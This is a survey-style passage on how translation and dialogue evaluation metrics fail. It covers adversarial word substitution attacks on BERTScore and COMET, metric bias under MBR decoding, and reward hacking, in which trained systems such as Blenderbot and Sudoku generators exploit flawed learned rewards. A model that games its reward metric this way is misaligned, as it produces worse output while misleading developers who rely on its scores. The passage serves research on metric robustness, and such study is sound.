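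A failed test establishes a definite weakness in a metric, however well the metric correlates with human ratings. BERTScore, for example, doesn't reliably penalise truncated news summaries. That finding is narrow, though, as the single-sentence translations show.

Passing a test establishes much less than failing one. BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, yet it predicts human ratings less well than the metrics that failed some of them. A metric that passes may also still give some bad texts high scores, because the testers damaged good texts in ways they had thought of beforehand, whereas an attacker can submit anything. He and colleagues acknowledge that a metric could pass all their tests and still have blind spots.

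He and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a program altered human translations one word at a time, always choosing the deletion or substitution that kept BERTScore highest. When it changed "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers", BERTScore rose by 0.28%. It also found swaps of "he" for "they" and "a" for "an". None of the planned tests had covered these errors. (Researchers using a different method found that COMET also has trouble with numbers and names.) When He and colleagues turned the discoveries into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore no longer failed, because each change raised the score only for some sentences and the average hid those cases.

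### Automatic word substitution

Attacks on text classifiers usually change a few words without changing the meaning, until the classifier gives a different answer. Leiter and colleagues tried three programs of this kind on translation metrics. Two, BERT-Attack and TextFooler, first estimate which words matter most for the score, then replace them with alternatives from BERT or from a list of words with similar vectors. The third is a version of TextFooler with tighter limits on grammar errors and changes in meaning.

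Leiter and colleagues divided the metrics' scores into three classes and took 440 German–English translations that every metric placed in the top class. An attack succeeded if it moved a translation into the bottom class. BERT-Attack and TextFooler succeeded often against trained metrics and least often against BLEU and similar metrics. This would count against the trained metrics if the altered translations had still been good.

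Three of the paper's authors checked 240 of the successful attacks and judged that on average only about 9% had preserved the meaning. One attack changed "It is simply too early for that" to "It is simply too after for that". The stricter program did less damage to the meaning but seldom succeeded. The annotators were judging their own experiment, though their agreement on whether the meaning had changed was reasonable (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

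These attack programs were designed for tasks where the right answer often stays the same when the wording changes. Replacing "Bill is rich" with "Tom is rich" doesn't change the sentiment of the sentence, but it makes a translation wrong. When a metric correctly lowers its score for the changed name, the program counts that as a successful attack.

### Metrics harsher than people

In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) dealt with this problem by letting the programs damage the translations, even if that changed their meaning, and then asking people how bad the damage was.

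They used 19,000 German–English triples of source, translation and reference from the WMT competitions of 2012, 2017 and 2022, and rescaled each metric to a standard deviation of 1 on this data. They counted a change if it lowered the score by more than one standard deviation and raised GPT-2's perplexity by no more than 10, a limit meant to keep the text fluent. The table gives the share of the 2022 translations for which each program found such a change.

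| How the program alters the text | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts, replaces or merges words, using a model that fills in blanks | 99.4% | 99.6% | 20.7% |
| Substitutes words with similar vectors | 70.8% | 75.1% | 11.8% |
| Deletes words | 43.8% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Swaps or changes letters | 9.1% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

Huang and Baldwin conclude from the last row that the metrics are insensitive to changed letters. The fluency limit could explain some of that result, since misspellings tend to raise perplexity and the program discarded any that raised it too much.

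The programs produced 102,176 altered translations. Fluent English speakers rated 2,800 of them, along with the originals, for how much of the reference's meaning they expressed. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and program, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating. In one example, a program changed "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" in a note about cooking without an oven. The human rating fell by 0.95 standard deviations and the COMET score fell by 2.44.

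Huang and Baldwin's rating procedure should, if anything, have weakened this result, because annotators saw both versions side by side with the changed words highlighted, which should make a difference seem larger. But the selection of examples strongly favoured it. The programs kept only changes that had lowered the metric by more than one standard deviation, with no matching selection for low human ratings. A metric whose penalties were noisy but right on average would look too harsh on such a sample. The scales may also differ. Huang and Baldwin rescaled the metrics on undamaged translations, but they normalised each annotator's ratings over a set that included damaged ones. The wider spread of those ratings would make each drop in human rating look smaller. Over-penalised changes are therefore easy to find, but it is uncertain whether COMET penalises a typical small error too heavily.

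The results on the 2022 translations are harder to dismiss. The two programs that insert or substitute words cut the correlation between metric and human ratings by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin used versions of the metrics from about 2020, and the 2022 systems translated better than those in the metrics' training data. They think the metrics had learned little about very good translations with a single flaw. This kind of over-penalisation could hurt a good system that words things unusually, though it doesn't help anyone pass off a bad text.

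### How BERTScore contradicts itself

BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so Huang and Baldwin could look for faults without human ratings. If an altered translation is very similar to the original, the two should be about equally similar to the reference. They searched for cases where BERTScore gave the original and altered versions nearly the maximum similarity to each other, but scored the altered version as clearly less similar to the reference than the original was.

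In one example, the reference mentions Latin American elements in a piece of music. The machine translation has "a lot of Latin American ingredients", and the program inserted the word "good" before "Latin". In standard deviations, the scores were

- original compared with itself: 2.127
- altered compared with original: 1.860
- original compared with reference: 0.325
- altered compared with reference: −0.077

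If you treat each score's shortfall from 2.127 as a distance, the altered text is 0.27 from the original, and the original is 1.80 from the reference. The altered text should then be at most 2.07 from the reference, because a direct route can't be longer than a detour, but it is 2.20 away.

Some of BERTScore's inconsistency may come from geometry and have nothing to do with language. BERTScore compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and cosines don't add up like distances. If three vectors lie at 0°, 30° and 60°, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.87, which is 0.13 short of 1. The outer pair has a cosine of 0.5, so its shortfall is 0.5, more than the other two combined. The inconsistency is also fairly rare, as Huang and Baldwin's best program found a case in only 2.6% to 5.8% of the sentences it tried, depending on the year.

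### COMET under unusual conditions

Zouhar and colleagues found that the 2022 COMET model gave the same translations different scores under two versions of its software package. From the old version to the new one, the average score rose from 0.796 to 0.837 for English–German translations and fell from 0.911 to 0.862 for English–Chinese. On a computer with Python 3.7, the ordinary installation command installs the old version.

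Numerical precision can matter even more. Storing COMET's parameters as 8-bit integers saves memory and time on an ordinary processor. It also raised the English–German average from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ranked the way people did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, which is worse than chance. Switching to 16-bit numbers made almost no difference. The shifts from old software and 8-bit storage are both larger than the 0.012 that Zouhar and colleagues gained with their year tags, and a careless developer could cause them by accident. Readers couldn't always check for such shifts, because 50 of the 417 papers that Zouhar and colleagues examined didn't state which COMET model they had used.

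They also tried hypotheses unlike anything a competent translation system would output. The table shows average scores for translations from English, with a reference.

| Hypothesis | Target: Russian | Target: Ukrainian | Target: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the correct language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
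| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the correct language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

COMET lowers a translation's score by 0.025 points when it is in Russian instead of the requested Ukrainian. The Ukrainian reference contains the information needed to detect the error, but COMET's encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors regardless of language. An unrelated sentence lowers the score by 0.36, although someone who reads only Ukrainian might well find the Russian text no more useful.

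For English–German, fluent unrelated sentences averaged 0.373, slightly more than empty lines, while unrelated sentences with their words shuffled averaged 0.244. For German–English, empty lines scored higher than fluent unrelated sentences. Their scores were especially high with COMETkiwi, which works without a reference. Empty lines scored 0.537, compared with 0.794 for a real system, and 8 of that system's 550 translations scored below the empty line for the same source.

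On a scale of 0 to 1, average human ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 to 0.91 depending on the language pair, and COMET learns these differences. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings from COMET's training data, its score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

All the unrelated sentences scored well below real translations on average. But Zouhar and colleagues drew those sentences at random from old reference translations, and an average over random sentences is weak evidence of the highest score that a deliberate search could find.

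They recommend setting the score to 0 for empty lines and for text in the wrong language, and running a word-matching metric such as BLEU as a second check. A language check would miss a fluent German sentence about the wrong subject. BLEU would usually catch it, but would also give lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

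## 2022–2025: Choosing outputs by metric score, and what COMET let through

Searching for a metric's mistakes requires a supply of candidate texts. A translation system can provide them by translating the same sentence in many ways, and some of the translations will contain errors that no tester would think to plant. If a program then keeps the highest-scoring candidate, any errors left in it are ones that the metric does not penalize enough.

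Developers already used a procedure of this kind to get better translations. The usual ways of generating a translation follow the system's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations and returns roughly the most probable complete one. But the most probable translation may not be the best. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German report that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage". Beam search produced 'The outbreak came "with announcement"', with a log probability of −2.82. A human translator correctly wrote that it occurred "predictably", but that translation has a much lower log probability of −18.1.

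*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* draws random samples from the translation system and lets a metric choose among them:

h* = argmax_{h ∈ C} (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} u(h, s)

C is the set of candidates, S is a set of samples that stand in for references, and u is the metric. C and S are usually the same samples, so MBR decoding picks the sample with the highest average metric score against all of them. Unlike the hill climbing on BLEU, it needs no human reference.

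In an invented example, a German sentence says that a museum opened in an old factory in 1970, and the system produces three samples:

- A: The museum opened in a former factory in 1970.
- B: The museum was opened in an old factory in 1980.
- C: In an old factory was opened the museum in 1970.

| Candidate | Scored against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
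| B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

B wins because its wording lies between the other two. A and C both have the right year, but this metric deducts only 0.02 for a wrong year. If it deducted 0.20, B's average would fall to 0.78 and A would win with 0.80.

### Wrong years and misspelt names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this procedure to find COMET's blind spots. They worried that researchers would optimise translation systems towards these, either slowly, by keeping whichever design scored best, or directly, through methods such as minimum risk training, which fine-tunes a system so that its likely outputs score well.

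Amrhein and Sennrich trained one system for German–English and one for English–German on about 5.6 million sentence pairs, and drew 100 samples for each of roughly 1,000 WMT 2021 sentences per direction. They then chose among the samples using four metrics: BLEU, chrF++ (which counts matching runs of characters and words), a 2020 COMET model trained on DA scores and a 2021 COMET model trained on MQM scores. Among the translations chosen with COMET, they noticed one that said a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970, and another that misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene". Most of the samples had these details right.

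To measure this at scale, they extracted the numbers from each source and its translation and calculated an F1 score, which would be 100 if the two sets always matched. For people's names, they compared the translation with the reference.

| How the translation was chosen | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
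| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET 2020 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Human translations score below 100 partly because the program counts "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked every reported number error by hand. About 3% of the numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of the numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model and 16.6% with the 2021 model. The evidence on names is weaker, because the 2020 model did about as well as BLEU in German–English.

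COMET's developers didn't design it to compare one machine translation with another, so using samples as references might have caused the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by choosing the sample closest to the two human translations instead. With the 2021 model, the F1 score for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in German–English and from 77.1 to 86.0 in English–German, so the poor references explain much of its bad result. With the 2020 model, the scores barely changed.

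They also altered the human translation one detail at a time and recorded how far the 2020 model's average score fell against the same 100 samples. Changing one digit of a number lowered the average by 0.024 points in German–English and 0.011 in English–German. Changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180, more than ten times as much. The imbalance was about as large when they altered beam search outputs and scored them against real references. BLEU scores fell more for altered numbers and names than for altered nouns. A translator can often choose between several nouns, so the original noun may not have matched anything even before the change, but a number usually has to match.

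The organisers of WMT 2021 had already tested COMET on translations with swapped numbers, and it mostly gave the correct version the higher score. The two results are compatible, because a metric passes such a contrastive test even if it deducts only 0.01 for the error. Real samples also differ in wording, and slightly better wording easily makes up for a deduction that small.

### A repair that partly worked

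COMET may have seen too few wrong numbers in training, so Amrhein and Sennrich created more examples. They took the roughly 640,000 rated translations in COMET's original training data, made about 61,000 copies with an altered number or name, and gave each copy the original human rating minus a penalty. They tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

With the largest penalty, the average deduction for an altered number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the deduction for an altered noun. Changing a single digit still lowered the score less than changing a single letter in a noun. The retrained model also chose better translations, as the last row of the table shows, but its F1 for numbers rose by only one to two points. It still ranked below both BLEU and chrF++ in English–German, and between them in German–English.

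Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, learns similar vectors for different numbers in its original training, and that a short round of fine-tuning may not separate them. That is plausible, though they didn't examine the vectors. The tenfold rise in deductions overstates how well retraining fixed the problem, because the new training data included most of the kinds of alteration in the sensitivity test, while translation systems make their own kinds of number errors. The improvement shrank when altered copies made up more than a tenth of the training data.

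Each retrained model's average correlation with human ratings was within 0.006 of the original's, so a meta-evaluation would have rated the repaired and faulty metrics as equally good.

### When choosing by metric helps

A metric with blind spots can still choose well on balance. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from a stronger translation system than Amrhein and Sennrich's, then had professional translators rate the outputs using MQM. MQM scores add up weighted errors, so lower is better. The table gives their English–German results, with BLEURT scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

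| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Translations chosen by BLEURT had significantly fewer errors than those from beam search. Major errors from words that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98. BLEU fell by almost nine points, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the better system. In German–English, error points also fell, from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

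In the BLEURT column, the chosen translations correctly score above the beam search output, but they also score above the human translation, which has less than a quarter as many error points. This happened even though the developers of this version of BLEURT had added random sentence pairs to its training data to make it more reliable on very bad translations.

Two changes to the set-up made choosing by metric score lower translation quality instead of raising it. Freitag and colleagues first replaced the translation system with one about a quarter of the size. Choosing by BLEURT then raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional translators' average rating, on a scale of 0 to 6, fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger system, their average rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67.

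They then returned to the larger system and used a QE metric to pick the highest-scoring sample directly. Translations chosen by two versions of COMET's QE model received human ratings of 4.05 and 3.44, both below beam search. Some were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding offers some protection against this, since an unrelated sentence usually gets low scores when the metric compares it with the other samples. A QE metric scores each sample alone, so overrating just one of 1,000 samples can be enough for it to select a bad translation.

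### The best text for a metric without references

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that any metric that uses no reference has this weakness. Such a metric is a function M(x, y) of the source x and the output y. A translation system also scores outputs given a source, and searches for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric is therefore effectively a translation system, and some search procedure will find its highest-scoring output at test time. In their view, ranking other systems by M rewards them for resembling the model inside the metric.

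Prism-src is the most obvious case of a metric that is really a translation model, because it scores a translation by its average log probability under one. Running beam search on that model directly produces a translation with a nearly maximal score. In one German source, a man isn't ill and only has "einen mächtigen Kater", a mighty hangover. "Kater" also means a tomcat, and the search produced "he has only one powerful cat". Prism-src gave this −0.4, a better score than the −1.6 it gave the correct human translation. In German–English, all but one of the WMT 2019 systems scored better on Prism-src than the human translations.

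COMET's QE model doesn't allow such a direct search, so Deutsch and colleagues took the candidates from beam search and kept the one it scored highest. The translations chosen this way averaged 0.478 in German–English, compared with 0.347 for the best competitor in 2019. The outputs of these searches often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of them, but Freitag and colleagues' human ratings of translations chosen by COMET's QE models also suggest that such translations are worse than their QE scores imply. COMET's QE model was less biased against human translations than Prism-src, probably because its training data included ratings of human translations.

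Optimising a reference-free metric causes trouble because the metric makes errors that are easy to find by search. The argument that such a metric is effectively a generation model doesn't establish a flaw by itself. A perfect bilingual reader grading without a reference would also judge only from the source and the output, and nobody would mind if systems converged on that reader's favourite translations. References don't prevent such a search, because MBR decoding can optimise a reference-based metric by using samples as references. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour rather than to measure progress, which seems sensible for the metrics they tested. QE metrics still have obvious gaps, such as the high scores for translations into the wrong language that Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mending the Holes*.

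### Evaluating with a different metric

Developers knew not to evaluate a system with the same metric they had used to choose its outputs, so they usually evaluated it with another one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether that works. They generated 128 translations of each sentence in 14 language pairs with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and chose among them with each of 17 metrics in turn. The table gives average scores for a few of these metrics. Lower scores are better for MetricX, a learned metric from Google. XCOMET is a later relative of COMET.

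| Chosen by | MetricX score | XCOMET score | COMET score | BLEURT score | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |

Each metric's highest score went to the translations selected with it. Scores on related metrics often improved too. For example, translations selected with MetricX scored three points higher on XCOMET than those from greedy decoding.

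Human raters mostly disagreed with the metrics. They marked errors in translations of 400 sentences in each of six language pairs, and choosing translations with a single metric brought no general improvement over greedy decoding. In Chinese–English, the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse than the greedy ones, even though other neural metrics scored them significantly higher.

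In one Chinese–English example, a seller says that a parcel hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET produced a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". A human rater gave that translation 10 penalty points for inaccuracy and the greedy translation none. But MetricX, where lower is better, scored it 0.26 and the greedy translation 0.66, and XCOMET gave it a perfect 1.000. Checking one metric's selection with the other would therefore have missed the error.

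These results contradict the earlier human ratings in favour of BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics used to help mainly by picking more fluent sentences, but translation systems have changed. Language models now write fluently, so there is little fluency left to gain that could offset the metric's errors. In Chinese–English customer reviews, choosing with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. The explanation fits these numbers, but the two studies also used different metrics. Kovacs and colleagues didn't show raters the translations that BLEURT had chosen, and only inferred from BLEURT's correlation with the other ratings that it wouldn't have done better.

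Their remedy is to rank the 128 candidates with each of several metrics and pick the candidate with the best average rank. Using a group of metrics whose licences allow commercial use produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding, and the best of all the tested methods in every language pair except English–Hindi. This is probably because the metrics have different faults. In the seller example, COMET gave the wrong translation a low score, and the candidate with the best average rank was clumsy but accurate. Only one person rated each translation, although the same person rated all the versions of a given sentence. The remedy also improves only the choice of translations. A developer who puts every good metric into the group has no independent metric left for evaluating the result.

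### Metric interference

That problem affected the 2024 WMT competition, where one entry, Tower-v2, had used COMET to choose its outputs. Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs in the organisers' automatic ranking, which relied on MetricX and COMETkiwi, but it did not come first in all 11 in the human ratings.

Several of the people who built Tower-v2 later studied this problem in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025). They call it *metric interference*, which occurs when the same metric, or a close relative, is used both to influence a system's outputs and to evaluate them. When they used COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese translations from a smaller version of Tower-v2, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of that size would mean that people favour the better system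 more than 90% of the time. A drop in chrF is weak evidence by itself, as BLEU's fall in Freitag and colleagues' experiment showed, but Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT 2024.

LLM judges weren't immune. Prometheus 2, a language model fine-tuned to grade texts, raised its own average grade from 3.54 to 4.06 when it chose the Chinese–English translations, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. (A judge can also favour text from its own model family without choosing anything.)

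Interference is weaker when a metric is used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 80,000 examples that one of three QE metrics had selected from a pool of 10 million. In English–Chinese, each metric scored the model trained on its own selection highest. In the other three language pairs, the model trained on COMETkiwi's selection usually scored highest regardless of the metric, which looks more like an effect of better data than of self-preference.

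They also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use a metric to choose its outputs, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the suspect system, replace the actual COMET score with the predicted one.

The other metrics also overrate the suspect system, but by less, so the prediction should be closer to the truth. To test this, Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy, which averages 1 − |p_h − p_m| over pairs of systems. Here p_h is the p-value for one system being better than the other based on human ratings, and p_m is the same p-value based on the metric's scores. If p_h is 0.05 and p_m is 0.45, the pair scores 0.6.

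On all pairs involving Tower-v2, COMET reached 0.8277, MetricX 0.8219 and XCOMET 0.8199, so switching to either of the other two would have made the ranking slightly worse. MintAdjust was practically the same as COMET, at 0.8278, and a little better among the strongest systems, at 0.685 compared with 0.678. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other competitors reached 0.866. Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing 18 versions on the same test data, so it would probably gain less on new systems.

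## 2022–2023: Models trained to please a metric, and the universal translations of BLEURT

MBR decoding leaves a translation system unchanged and only picks among its outputs. A developer can also train the system on the metric's score, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. If the metric overrates some kind of bad text, each training step can make that text more common. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer rather than by producing better output.

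### How minimum risk training moves probability

Translation systems normally learn by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each word in a human translation. *Minimum risk training (MRT)* works on whole translations instead. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to neural systems. The system produces several candidate translations of a training sentence, the metric scores each one, and training adjusts the system's parameters θ to minimise the expected loss, or risk:

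R(θ) = Σ_{(x, r)} Σ_{y ∈ S(x)} Q(y | x) · Δ(y, r)

Q(y | x) = P(y | x; θ)^α / Σ_{y′ ∈ S(x)} P(y′ | x; θ)^α

Here x is the source, r is the reference and S(x) is the set of candidates. The loss Δ is usually the negative of the metric's score. P is the probability the system assigns to a candidate, and Q rescales these probabilities to sum to 1 over S(x). A small α gives unlikely candidates more weight. Training doesn't require differentiating the metric, so any metric can be used. Shen and colleagues used BLEU with about 100 sampled candidates per sentence, and their system's translations scored significantly better on BLEU than those from maximum likelihood training alone.

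In an invented example, the system has two candidates for a German sentence about a train. "The train is late" has a probability of 0.9 and a metric score of 0.80. "The train is late late late" has a probability of 0.1, but the metric wrongly gives it 0.84. With α = 1 and q as the probability of the bad candidate, the expected score is

U = 0.80 · (1 − q) + 0.84 · q = 0.80 + 0.04q

which is highest when q = 1. Training changes q through its log-odds z = ln(q / (1 − q)), and the slope is dU/dz = 0.04 · q(1 − q). If each step moves z by 100 times the slope (a large step, to keep the table short), the bad candidate takes over quickly.

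| Step | Probability of the bad candidate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.822 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.835 |

The gap of 0.04 affects only how fast this happens. With a smaller gap the bad candidate would still win in the end, so a metric that scores bad text only slightly higher than good text can do a lot of damage in training.

The starting probability also matters. If the bad candidate had started at 0.0001, the first slope would have been 900 times smaller, and the system would seldom have produced that candidate. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that this severely limits what such training can do. They simulated the choice of a single word, starting from a real translation system's probabilities, and gave the right word twice the reward of the ten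 initially most likely words. After 100,000 steps, the right word was the most probable only where it had started second. Likely words tended to gain probability even when every word got the same reward.

Those simulations mainly used REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward, but MRT behaved much the same. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, note that MRT at least explores more, because it learns from several samples per source. Experiments with chatbots soon showed that a metric's blind spot for strange text can cause problems in practice, even if training mostly amplifies outputs that were already likely.

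### A question about the car

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) deliberately used training as an attack. They trained Blenderbot, a chatbot that Facebook researchers published in 2020, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The reward was the score from one of six dialogue metrics, none of which needs a reference. They ran each metric on three collections of conversations, ten times per collection, and kept the run with the highest score.

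In 13 of the 18 combinations of metric and collection, the chatbot gave essentially one fixed reply to everything. In three it repeated the conversation so far, and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. With MAUDE as the metric, for example, it answered everyday conversations with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" When two people were discussing a meeting with a superior, MAUDE scored this reply 0.99 out of 1.

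The table shows the results for DailyDialog, the collection of everyday conversations. The correlations come from a separate test in which crowdworkers rated replies written by people and several chatbots.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Score of human replies | Score of the learned strategy | Score of a plain copy of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval version | 0.56 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
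| USR, combined version | 0.56 | 7.904 | 7.091 | 9.429 |
| USR, masked-word version | 0.14 | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.811 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.921 |
| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.233 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.435 | 0.0002 |

The failures of the two USR versions with a correlation of 0.56 are more telling than ATT's, because both versions scored a plain copy of the conversation above the human reply. ATT's failure looks the most dramatic, since the reply it scored highly was a jumble of exclamations and asterisks. But its scores hardly matched people's ratings on these conversations, and its scores for human replies were close to zero.

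Training also missed some of the easiest ways to get a high score. For the combined version of USR, the chatbot learned a template that scored 7.091, although copying the conversation would have scored 9.429. This kind of attack therefore gives only a lower limit on how much a metric's scores can be inflated.

Most of the fixed replies were polite, all-purpose remarks that a chatbot would be fairly likely to make anyway. This fits Choshen and colleagues' account, but ATT's jumbled reply doesn't. Deriu and colleagues' objective contained only the metric's score, so nothing kept the chatbot close to its original behaviour. In one run they plotted, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of conversations that got the same reply rose from 0% to 94%.

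### Sudokus that end in 7

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, looked at where errors in a learned reward come from. Their training did include a restraint. It maximised the average of

R(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)]

where R is the reward, π the model in training and p₀ the same model before reinforcement learning. The part in brackets grows when the model produces texts that p₀ considered unlikely, and β sets how much that costs. Averaged over the model's outputs, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

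Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to control the errors exactly. A generator was given the start of a valid grid to complete, and was rewarded according to a classifier's estimate of how likely the full grid was to be valid. They built a different flaw into the classifier's training data for each experiment.

| Flaw in the training data | Classifier's accuracy on test grids | Valid grids from the trained generator |
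|---|---|---|
| 500 of a million grids wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Almost all invalid grids repeat a digit in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% early in training |
| No grids ending in 2 to 9 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the experiment with wrong labels, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and the average reward rose above 0.8. A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the same noisy data had completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Only 0.05% of the labels were wrong, but Pang and colleagues had arranged that no other grid, valid or invalid, ended in 7, so all the classifier's evidence about a final 7 was wrong. The same number of random labeling mistakes would probably do much less harm.

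The same problems occurred with real text. For Chinese–English translation, Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on expert annotations to predict whether each word was free of errors, and added up the predictions to get the reward. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the data as correct, so the scorer gave an ellipsis a nearly perfect score wherever it appeared. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run the overused word was "conduct", which led to translations such as "countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". About 95% of its occurrences in the data were error-free, but so are most words in a translation, so it's less clear that an unusual correlation caused the overuse.

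For summaries, the reward was a classifier that predicts whether a summary is faithful to the articles. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After training on this reward, the model produced summaries of at most two tokens over 90% of the time. A nearly empty summary contains nothing false, so rating it faithful was arguably correct, but the reward didn't measure anything else that people want from a summary.

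In their last experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a German–English translation model with BLEURT as the reward. Training raised the average BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, but among translations of sources longer than 180 tokens, repetition increased along with the score. BLEURT gave these long translations an average of 42.7 when more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats, and 42.3 when fewer than 20% were. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations in BLEURT's training data exceeded the 40% level.

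A difference of 0.4 points is hardly an incentive to repeat. Repetition had little effect on BLEURT's score here, but it may have increased during training without being rewarded. Choshen and colleagues found that likely outputs gain probability even under a constant reward, and translation systems often give repetition a high probability. Pang and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the tests by He and colleagues, in which BLEURT lowered its score for repetition in ordinary sentences, because Pang and colleagues used a smaller, distilled version and looked only at very long texts.

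### One hotel review for a thousand sentences

In 2023 Yan and colleagues used MRT to train translation systems on six metrics, BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. UniTE is a learned metric built, like COMET, on XLM-RoBERTa, and they tested it both with and without the source. The systems translated between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. Each was a Transformer-base model, a standard small design. They trained it first by maximum likelihood and then by MRT, using 12 candidates per sentence from beam search, and kept the version that scored highest on the metric used for training.

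The table shows how the scores changed for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
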